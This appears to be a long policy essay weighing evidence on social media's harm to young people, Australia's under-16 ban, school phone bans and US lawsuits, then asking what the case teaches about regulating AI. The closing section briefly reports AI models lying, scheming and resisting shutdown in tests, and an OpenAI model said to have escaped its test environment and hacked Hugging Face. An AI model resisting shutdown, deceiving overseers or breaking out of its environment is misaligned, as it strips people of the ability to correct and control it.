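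Participants who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore measured the effect of leaving Instagram while still being able to use apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and giving up all of them might do more. Haidt and Rausch put more weight on a 2025 meta-analysis by Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues, which pooled 32 experiments in reducing social media use and found clear falls in depression and anxiety. They argue that its results could mean about a third fewer cases among people who cut back. That is a large extrapolation from trials that mostly lasted a week or two. Participants also know they have cut back and may report feeling better because they expect to. Among the seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the largest effect, 0.47 standard deviations, came from one with only 140 participants.

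Neither of Allcott's experiments included anyone under 18, and the participants in Burnell's trials were mostly young adults. For ethical reasons, nobody has randomly assigned some children to start using social media at 10 and others to wait until 16. The evidence about younger teenagers therefore depends mainly on surveys and cohort studies. When Allcott and colleagues applied such methods to their own participants, they found that the results could be badly wrong. The errors were unpredictable, and some estimates pointed in the wrong direction.

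### What an effect of 0.1 standard deviations means

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to the 54th. Most people would not notice such a change in themselves. Allcott and colleagues found a smaller average effect, which they equate to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

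Across a population the same effect matters more, because a small shift in the average pushes many people past the point where they need help. Suppose 10 percent of teenagers are depressed enough to need treatment, and everyone's mental health then worsens by 0.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the share rises to almost 12 percent. In a country with 25 million teenagers, that is nearly half a million more who need treatment. The same calculation puts the other effects on a common scale:

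| Change | Size in standard deviations | Share needing treatment if everyone worsened by this much (starting from 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks without Instagram | 0.041 | 10.7% |
| Six weeks without Facebook | 0.060 | 11.1% |
| Facebook's arrival at a college | 0.085 | 11.6% |
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 | 15.6% |
| Decline in Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 | 18.1% |

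The effects can also vary widely from person to person. If social media lowers wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations on average, it might lower everyone's by that amount, or it might lower one person's in ten by a full standard deviation and leave the rest unharmed. The college study found larger effects among vulnerable students, but the 2020 experiment found no significant difference in effect between people who started out in a good emotional state and those in a bad one.

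The effects in the table are much smaller than the decline among young Americans. This comparison doesn't show how much of the decline social media caused, because spending a few weeks away from it may have a very different effect from a whole generation growing up with it. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under assumptions they call relatively strong.

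### Are heavy users addicted?

Haidt and many other critics call social media addictive, but neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises an addiction to it. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, includes gambling disorder among the addictions and lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, in force since 2022, recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Clinicians diagnose gaming disorder from lost control over gaming, a growing priority for it over other interests, and continued play despite harm, not from hours of play alone. The pattern must seriously affect the person's life and normally last at least a year.

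By that standard, heavy use of social media is not in itself addiction. Haidt and Rausch report that a third of American adolescents say they are on a major platform "almost constantly". Some of them may have lost control of their use, while others may be there because their friends are. But a condition can be real before diagnostic manuals include it, as supporters of a gaming diagnosis argued for years.

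Economists use the word "addiction" more loosely, for a habit that feeds on itself and that people would like to cut back. In the 2018 experiment, people who had left Facebook for a month used its mobile app 22 percent less several weeks after they were free to return. Allcott and colleagues say this could mean that Facebook is habit-forming, or that people had discovered they liked life without it. In a later paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of their adult participants' social media use. That is a substantial amount of unwanted use, but it does not show that the participants were clinically addicted.

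Researchers who want to separate unhealthy use from heavy use often ask about "problematic" use. In *Social Media Use and Mental Health Outcomes in Secondary School Students*, Punukollu, Unnam and Unnam (2026) set out to test whether problematic use is more strongly linked to poor mental health than time spent is. This comparison risks being circular, because questionnaires on problematic use commonly include questions about going online to escape troubles or feeling distressed when unable to go online. A depressed teenager may therefore score highly partly because of the depression.

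### Where experts agree

The broadest attempt to find agreement brought together more than 120 researchers, including Haidt and Rausch, to judge 26 claims. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their answers, see the group's and then revise their own. Capraro, Globig and colleagues released the result in 2025 as a "consensus statement" and later retitled it *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*. A large majority of the researchers accepted that adolescent mental health has declined in several Western countries, that heavy phone and social media use can cause sleep problems, and that such use correlates with attention problems and behavioural addiction. They judged the evidence for most of the other claims insufficient.

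Some of the publicity made the agreement sound stronger than that. The psychologist Ruben Arslan, whose views are close to those in the statement, complains in *Consensus* (2025) about posts that announced a "ton of consensus" and likened dissent to denying climate change. He also asks what kind of experts chose to take part.

Haidt and Rausch wrote *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) at the invitation of the World Happiness Report, whose theme that year was social media. They claim there is overwhelming evidence of severe and widespread direct harm, such as sexual extortion and cyberbullying, and they count depression separately as an indirect harm. The distinction is important to their argument because a product can be unsafe for many children even if it has little effect on a country's average wellbeing.

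*Happiness and social media* (2026), by the report's editors, concludes more cautiously that heavy use is an important part of the explanation for falling youth wellbeing in some countries, but not all of it. According to the University of Oxford's *World Happiness Report 2026 shows a complex global picture* (2026), young people's ratings of their lives fell by almost one point out of ten over a decade in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while they rose on average in the rest of the world. Young people elsewhere use social media about as much, so something else must differ between the two groups of countries.

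Two further findings complicate the case for a ban. Young people who used social media for less than an hour a day reported higher wellbeing than those who did not use it. In the World Happiness Report's *International evidence on happiness and social media* (2026), which covered 47 countries, the gain in life satisfaction associated with a strong sense of belonging at school was six times as large as the gain associated with low social media use. Both findings are correlations, so they are open to the same doubts as the correlations between social media use and harm.

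The newest reviews have not settled the question. *An Overview of the Effects of Social Media Use* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as inconsistent, with both harms and benefits. *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Lien and Feng, 2026) combined 59 studies with 547,697 participants and found no significant differences by region or gender, which counts against the view that girls in English-speaking countries are hit hardest. Few researchers now dispute that heavy users have worse mental health on average, and the evidence is no longer only correlational. It is still unclear how large the effect on children is and how much it contributed to the national declines in mental health.

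### What legislators could know

American states began to restrict children's access to social media in 2023, and Australia passed its minimum age of 16 in November 2024. By then legislators could have read the college study and the 2018 experiment, which both pointed to small average harms among adults. They also had *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (National Academies, 2023), in which, as Mansfield and colleagues (2025) note, a committee of American experts found that the published research did not support the conclusion that social media had changed adolescents' health at the population level. The 2020 experiment's results on wellbeing, the Delphi review and the Melbourne results all came later.

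The legislators therefore acted on a plausible danger before anyone had measured it well in children. The laws may still be justified, because waiting would prolong the harm if it is real, and a government may reasonably demand less proof to restrict a product for 13-year-olds than for adults. But the legislators could not tell from the evidence how much a ban would help. No researcher had studied what happens when all of a country's under-16s lose their accounts at the same time, and if Haidt is right about the collective trap, studies of individuals could not have predicted the effect.

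## What has the campaign against phones and social media won?

Campaigners have won more against phones and social media than earlier critics won against novels or radio. Many countries now keep phones out of classrooms, Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts, and Meta has agreed to pay American states up to $18 billion and to redesign its apps for teenagers. But these victories have had limited effect so far. Three months after Australia's law took effect, most children who'd had accounts still had one.

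### Why campaigners wanted a law

In *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt called for no smartphones before about 14, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play. A family could adopt most of this on its own, but few will if Haidt is right that children who go without phones and social media are left out when their peers have them.

The best evidence for the trap comes from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). The researchers first asked how much money each student would want to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if the other students at the college would leave too, the average user was willing to pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok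 and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Economists would normally take the first pair of figures as proof that people benefit from a product.

Suppose a college has 100 average TikTok users. Each would be $59 worse off quitting alone, so nobody quits, even though they would each be $28 better off if all 100 left together. Paying each user $59 to quit would cost $5,900. A rule that removed everyone at once would require no payments, and the average user would welcome it. Students without accounts valued this even more and would have paid an average of $67 for the others to leave TikTok.

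These are averages, and some students would have been worse off if everyone had quit together. The participants were also adults making choices about a single month, so we can't tell from the experiment how 13-year-olds would value years without an account. The experiment also didn't measure harm to mental health. It does show that heavy use of an app is poor evidence that its users are glad it exists.

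People can also get out of such a trap without a law. Wait Until 8th, an American parents' pledge to delay smartphones, takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, so that no child is the only one without a smartphone. But a pledge covers only the families who sign it, and a teenager's friends may be in other years or at other schools.

### From hearings to age limits

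American politicians held many hearings on social media before they passed much legislation. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the Senate that the company knew from its own research that Instagram harmed some teenagers. In February 2022 two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. At a hearing in January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, turned to face bereaved parents and apologised for what they had been through. The Senate passed the bill that July by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it, partly because of worries that it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

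The states moved faster. Utah passed the first law requiring parental consent for minors' accounts in March 2023, but judges blocked similar laws in Arkansas and Ohio on free speech grounds. By December 2026 all 50 states had introduced measures to restrict or regulate minors' access, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026), but many had met legal obstacles or lost in court.

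School phone bans spread with much less resistance. France banned phones in primary and middle schools in 2018, in 2023 Florida became the first American state to restrict them by law, and by late 2025 more than 30 states had laws or policies on phones in school. UNESCO counted 79 education systems with bans at the end of 2024. Schools already set rules for their own premises, and a ban during lessons costs technology companies little, so few powerful groups had a reason to oppose the bans.

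Australia went furthest, setting a minimum age of 16 for accounts on platforms that include Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. Bereaved parents and the country's largest newspaper group campaigned for an age limit, and both main parties supported it. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it, and it took effect on 10 December 2025.

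Other governments began to copy Australia's law before anyone knew whether it worked. According to *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the French National Assembly has passed a bill to keep under-15s off social media, and Denmark, Malaysia, Poland, Slovenia and Spain have considered their own limits. Britain announced plans in June 2026 for restrictions on under-16s, which are expected in spring 2027, according to Biometric Update's *New data on age check circumvention helps build case for platform accountability*.

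### What changed in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is evaluating the law over two years with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results. Just before the law took effect, the regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each. In March and April 2026 it surveyed only 1,021 of these families again, to avoid tiring participants before later rounds. The main figures come from the 803 children in that group who were still under 16.

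| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
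| Used social media without their parent being aware (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell much less than account-holding because children can watch a good deal without an account. Much of the difference comes from YouTube, where 23.3 percent of the children had an account at the follow-up but 73.6 percent had used the site in the past four weeks. About 13 percent of all the children had an account on a restricted platform before the law and none afterwards, but roughly three-quarters of that group kept using a restricted platform. Another 5 percent had acquired an account they did not have before.

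The regulator found little or no change in children's wellbeing, offline activities or family conflict, and 65.4 percent of the children said the law had not affected them. Boys reported using social media less often than before, but girls, the group Haidt worries about most, did not.

The survey can't separate the law's effects from other changes in those months because it has no comparison group of children the law didn't cover. Children tend to open more accounts as they get older, so the law probably caused the drop in accounts. It is harder to say why messaging rose or why parents knew less. Some children may have started hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed the law had dealt with the problem.

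Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect with a separate study of 408 adolescents. A teenager who has just turned 16 is much like one who is a few weeks younger, except that only the older one may hold an account. If the law worked, use should change abruptly at age 16. They surveyed the teenagers before the law and about three months after it, and found no clear difference.

Several news reports took this to mean the ban had failed, but the study was too small to show that. Its main comparison used only 49 teenagers just under the cutoff and 38 just over it. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, a range that covers almost any effect a law could have. The researchers had planned for a sample that could detect a fall in daily use from 90 to 45 percent,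 but few laws change teenagers' habits that much in three months.

The study's simpler figures are slightly more favourable to the law. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over. A partly effective law might produce this pattern, but the older group included only about 100 people, and daily use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. More than 85 percent of the under-16s in the study were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts, which is consistent with the regulator's much larger survey.

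### Why so many accounts survived

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and it lets them choose how to check ages. It doesn't punish children or their parents. Enforcement therefore depends on companies finding and removing their own users, which they have little commercial reason to do thoroughly.

The public health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* (2026) that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". The regulator asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2 percent said that a platform's age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4 percent had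 used a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Barnes and colleagues found that the most common age check asked teenagers to state their age.

Stricter checks can change behaviour. According to Barnes and colleagues, access to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30 to 50 percent after sites had to verify ages, although VPN subscriptions surged. But teenagers may try harder to get round a ban that separates them from their friends. Biometric Update describes a survey in which nearly half of English and Welsh teenagers said they would find ways to keep using social media if a law restricted it.

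The Australian government says that platforms have removed more than 5 million accounts held by under-16s (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). This figure can be consistent with the survey because a child can have several accounts, and some of those removed may have been unused. The number of children without an account is a better measure of the law's success than the number of accounts removed.

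The regulator announced in March 2026 that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty, it must persuade a court that a company failed to take reasonable steps. That means examining what each company could have done, how well it would have worked and what it would have cost (eSafety, 2026). The government has since given the regulator power to demand internal documents and doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million. In October the communications minister said she expected all five platforms to face legal action, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*.

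정 (2026), in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, reported for the South Korean broadcaster SBS that Reddit and an Australian civic group were also challenging the law in court as a violation of free expression, and that Australia's highest court held its first full hearing in November. In October the lower house had passed another bill, which would make platforms protect children from features such as endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms.

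Three months is too soon to judge some of the law's aims. The regulator began to move towards enforcement only at the end of March, when the follow-up surveys were already under way. In an article republished as Switzer's *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media* (2026), the public health researcher Samuel Cornell compares the law to Britain's ban on ever selling tobacco to anyone born after 2008. He argues that it would mainly benefit young children who have not yet joined social media, and that its full effects might take a decade to appear. That is a good reason to wait before judging wellbeing, but a weaker excuse for the companies' failure to remove the remaining accounts, since they had a year to prepare.

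If some children keep their accounts despite a ban, it may not release the others from the collective trap. A girl who loses her account while her friends keep theirs is in the same position as the students who wanted $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed. Some children in the regulator's survey said they felt less connected. But fewer children than before thought that those without social media were missing out, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent. If those changes continue, staying off social media will become easier even for children whom the platforms haven't removed.

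### Do school phone bans work?

Researchers have had longer to study phone bans in schools. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (2025), by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues, compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 of which restricted phones and 10 of which allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total use across the week and their mental wellbeing were about the same as at the other schools.

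Goodyear and colleagues surveyed the schools at a single point in time, so they could not see what changed when a school introduced a ban. Schools with more troubled pupils might have been quicker to restrict phones, which would hide a benefit. In *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024), Sara Abrahamsson followed Norwegian middle schools as they adopted bans in different years. She found less bullying after a ban, and fewer visits by girls to specialists for psychological problems.

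David Figlio and Umut Özek studied Florida's ban in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (2025). They compared schools with heavy phone use before the ban to schools with less, expecting the ban to matter more in the first group. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black students, as schools punished pupils who broke the new rule, and then began to fall. Test scores improved in the second year, and unexcused absences fell.

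The study with the strongest design is *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (2025), a randomised trial by Alp Sungu and colleagues with nearly 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges. Requiring students to hand in their phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, with larger gains for weaker students, but the researchers found no significant change in wellbeing.

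These studies suggest that a ban is a cheap way to improve learning a little. Apart from the Norwegian results, they provide less evidence that it improves mental health. If Haidt is right about lost sleep and constant comparison with others, much of the damage happens at home, where a school's rules don't apply.

### What American courts decided

Families, school districts and states have filed thousands of lawsuits against social media companies. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs have mostly challenged the design of the products. They claim that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll encourage compulsive use and that the companies knew the risks.

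A young woman known as KGM brought the first of these cases to reach a jury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube appealed days later.

KGM's was a test case, chosen to help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. Its verdict did not bind other juries. The jurors had to decide only whether the companies were responsible for harm to one person, so they could not settle how much social media has contributed to depression across the country. Since then the companies have mostly avoided verdicts. One plaintiff dropped her remaining claims before a trial set for August. In the next case Meta settled with both plaintiffs, the second after jury selection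 had begun in October, which left Snap as the only defendant expected to face trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

The larger sums have gone to state governments. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for harm to children in March, and that the penalties in that case eventually reached $942 million. The court also ordered safety measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. A separate $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico concerns data privacy and hate speech, so it did not result from the campaign over teenagers.

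Meta settled with almost every state on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. The settlement is worth up to $18 billion, including a separate $1 billion deal with Texas, and still needed the judge's approval when Meta announced it. New Mexico is not part of it, and Florida refused to join. Florida's attorney general called the payouts "peanuts" (Outlook India, *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States*, 2026). The guaranteed part is $12.7 billion over ten years, or $1.27 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion.

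The promised changes to the apps may matter more than the money. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a lockout from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can remove. Meta must also hide like counts on minors' posts and give an independent auditor broad access to its information. A default is much stronger than an optional tool. Trial evidence showed that only 1.8 percent of teenagers had used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which Meta had promoted as a protection.

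Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make similar payments and changes. That condition saves Meta money if its rivals refuse, but it also reflects the risk that a company that limits teenagers' use on its own will lose them to competitors. A two-hour limit on Instagram could send teenagers to TikTok, just as the adults who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment switched to other apps.

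## How good a guide to AI is the social media case?

Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but no American state required parental consent for minors' accounts until 2023. Many people who want rules for AI say that governments waited until social media was too entrenched to control easily and are about to repeat the mistake. The comparison works well for chatbots that children use as companions, but it is a much weaker guide to the danger that an advanced AI system could escape human control.

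### The case for acting early

In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (Schneier on Security, March 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe five attributes that AI shares with social media. Advertising rewards companies for holding people's attention. It also leads to surveillance, because advertisers pay more to reach people whose habits a company knows. Virality spreads outrageous and false posts, which AI makes cheaper to produce. Lock-in keeps unhappy users from leaving, since their friends and photos stay behind, and an AI assistant that had learned everything about them would be just as hard to replace. Monopolisation then lets a few companies treat their users worse. Schneier and Sanders think the biggest mistake with social media was to leave it unregulated, and that with AI "it's not too late".

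Part of this forecast has held up. The best-known chatbots relied mainly on subscriptions in 2024, but OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. But none of the five attributes explains how people might lose control of AI. A company that ran no advertisements and let its customers leave easily could still build a system it couldn't control. Schneier and Sanders call antitrust law the government's strongest lever over tech companies, but more competitors might increase the risk of losing control if they were all racing to build the same thing.

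Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, centres his argument on the race between companies. He and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigned against addictive design in social media before it turned to AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, a talk from 2023, Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because fairly simple algorithms chose what each person saw. They argue that engineers didn't intend to harm anyone, but the companies were competing for attention and none could stop alone. By the time the harm was plain, teenagers' social lives, journalism and elections all depended on the platforms, which made regulation very hard. Harris and Raskin want to deal with new AI "before it becomes entangled in our society".

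Harris thinks an industry's incentives predict its effects better than its promises do. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* (2024), an essay for The Economist, he says the "wait-and-see approach" to social media had devastating results and calls for laws making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In a TED talk, *The Narrow Path* (2025), he also proposes limits on manipulative AI companions for children.

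Harris's lesson depends partly on how much harm social media did. He calls it a "totally preventable societal catastrophe" and blames it for the anxiety and depression of today's young people, but researchers still disagree about how much it contributed. If the harm was modest, waiting did less damage than he thinks. His point about entrenchment is stronger. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era*, from an American group that advises parents, says that Congress has not passed a single law to protect children from addictive social media, despite years of hearings.

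### Have the campaigners just switched panics?

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) accuses Harris and other critics of social media of turning to AI when extinction began to get more attention than phones. Its best evidence is Harris's use of a survey. In 2023 he repeatedly said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI, but only 3 percent of the 4,271 experts the surveyors contacted had answered that question. When the journalist Kara Swisher raised the survey's weakness, Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later he co-wrote a New York Times article centered on the same figure.

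The Daily Beast also mocks his claim in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* that "no one ever said this about the bicycle". That claim overlooks the scare over "bicycle face".

These are good reasons to check Harris's claims, but they don't show that the fear of AI is mistaken. AI Impacts later surveyed 2,778 researchers, and 38 to 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many scientists who fear a catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton, did not come to AI from the campaign against social media.

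Harris also changed his subject more slowly than the word "pivot" suggests. In the 2023 talk, Raskin told the audience that he and Harris had not come to discuss an AI takeover, though he called it a real concern. By 2025 Harris was saying he had been very sceptical of such scenarios until he saw evidence of models lying and scheming when told they would be shut down. A campaigner looking for attention might have made the same shift, so the timing doesn't show what his motives were.

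The claim that fears about AI repeat older ones is more accurate in education. The education writer Leon Furze observes in *AI and the Techlash* that warnings about what chatbots do to young people's minds are almost identical to earlier warnings about screen time. He thinks much of the anger, whatever the product, is at the tech companies and at years of poor regulation.

### Does the lesson carry over to a catastrophe?

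*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies on 21 features. They share 12, including personalisation and algorithms whose decisions outsiders cannot follow. Among the differences, a chatbot talks with one person at a time while a social network connects many. Appel concludes that for regulators most of the differences are of degree, not kind. That is reasonable for her subject, how companies moderate content, but the differences are much larger if the worry is a catastrophe.

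People who say social media harmed them can tell legislators and juries what happened. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, but it has no victims yet who could testify. Legislators would have to act on behalf of people who mostly don't feel threatened.

Governments can also still correct much of what they got wrong about social media. Australia's age limit took effect 19 years after Facebook opened to the public, and it can still protect children who have not yet joined. If an AI system escaped control and killed or permanently overpowered humanity, nobody could correct the mistake.

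Waiting gave researchers useful evidence about social media, from Facebook's gradual spread and from experiments in which volunteers stopped using it. Researchers cannot measure the chance of an AI catastrophe this way. They can learn from tests in which models resist shutdown and from small real-world incidents, but they must then judge what those imply for systems that do not exist yet. Developers also build more capable systems in the meantime, so the evidence may always be about the previous generation.

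The two cases also differ in who is caught in a collective trap. On social media it is users, who stay because their friends do, while in frontier AI it is mainly developers. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Harris says that many AI companies aren't profitable but are racing for "technological dominance", and each has reason to fear that slowing down would let a rival win.

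Social media companies also faced a trap like this, which is why part of Meta's settlement depends on what its rivals do. But one country can largely free its teenagers from a trap among users, because most of their friends live there. A country that restrained only its own AI developers would still be in danger from systems built elsewhere.

An age limit on social media keeps vulnerable people away from a product that everyone else may go on using. A similar limit on AI would not protect teenagers from a catastrophic risk, such as a system escaping human control, because the danger would not depend on who had an account. To reduce that danger, a law would have to limit what companies build, for example by forbidding them to train systems above a certain level of capability until they could show that the systems were safe.

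### Chatbots and children

Chatbots that children use as companions resemble social media much more closely. They have identifiable victims, researchers can study their effects over time, and a legislature can correct a bad rule. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning and taking his own life. Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) cites a Common Sense Media report in which 86 percent of children aged 9 to 17 interacted with AI and 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with a chatbot.

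The case for a law is weaker for chatbots than for social media in one respect. A girl who stops using a chatbot doesn't lose touch with her friends, so her parents can act alone without isolating her. She may still find it hard to stop if she has come to think of the chatbot as a friend.

Legislators moved much faster on chatbots than on social media. California passed its first companion chatbot law in October 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law requires platforms to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, according to The Independent's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Governor Gavin Newsom mentioned chatbots and social media together when he signed it. Deaths and lawsuits had prompted the concern, so legislators again acted on a plausible danger before researchers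 had measured it well.

The laws that followed in 2026 copy social media rules closely. Colorado's law bans points and rewards that encourage children to keep chatting, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes a stricter Californian measure, Adam's Law, under which companies must check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children get no push notifications and can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, the same daily limit Meta accepted for teenagers.

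New York's law on children's use of AI chatbots, signed in October 2026, takes its approach to age checks from the state's earlier law on addictive social media feeds, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). The chatbot law bans 12 kinds of feature for under-18s, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, and encouragement to keep secrets.

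California signed laws on AI chatbots and social media on the same day. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed Adam's Law together with a ban on infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16. Another new law places a four-year moratorium on making or selling chatbot toys for children under 16.

The objections are also familiar from social media. The industry group Tech:NYC complained of "vague language" in New York's law, according to AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). Some bereaved parents opposed Colorado's bill because they thought it gave families a "false sense of safety" and shielded companies from lawsuits. Age checks may be the weak point, as they were in Australia.

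Adam's Law also requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot, document how they have reduced those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Legislators could adapt these duties to the larger dangers of frontier AI far more easily than they could adapt an age limit. Deciding what an auditor should look for would be hard, though, because nobody has a reliable test of whether a highly capable system will stay under control.

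### Does anger over social media help or distract?

The two causes already share organisations. In The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), children's online safety groups and AI safety groups jointly urged Democrats in Congress to reject the backing of Leading the Future, a political fund that wants to override state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about advanced AI, signed a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2026) supporting a bill on children and chatbots.

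Conservatives have built a similar alliance. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports the launch of the Alliance for a Better Future, which combines conservative groups with advocates of online child safety and AI laws. The alliance expects to spend at least $10 million in its first year, according to Fox News.

Distrust of social media companies probably carries over to AI too, because Google and Meta run social platforms and also develop AI. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American voters for the think tank Third Way. Only 20 percent had a favourable view of social media companies, and 7 percent trusted tech companies to set their own child safety policies.

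Still, anger over social media can't be the whole reason voters want AI rules. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 57 percent of 2,840 voters wanted significant regulation of AI, but far fewer wanted it for social media.

Voters support rules for both children's chatbots and frontier AI, but they feel more strongly about children's chatbots. Third Way found 83 percent support for safety standards for chatbots that children use and 84 percent for standards for the most powerful models. Strong support was 70 percent for the children's standards and 58 percent for the frontier standards, which gives politicians a reason to address children's chatbots first.

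Some campaigners want to use that difference. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that worries like these can create demand for broader rules. They work for organisations that want such rules, and their search data can't show which rules people had in mind.

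Worry about children may not be enough to make a catastrophe seem plausible. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberals and conservatives (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants supported policies such as federal testing and a "kill switch" whether or not they feared a catastrophe. In July, warnings from AI executives persuaded liberals but not conservatives that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about. In August, the researchers instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and far more participants took the risk seriously. Focus groups are small, and different people may have attended the two rounds, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

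The best experiments test the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, in which they showed people news headlines. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, and did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People therefore seem able to hold both concerns at once. This makes it less likely that anger over social media crowds out fear of a catastrophe, though Hoes and Gilardi did not test that.

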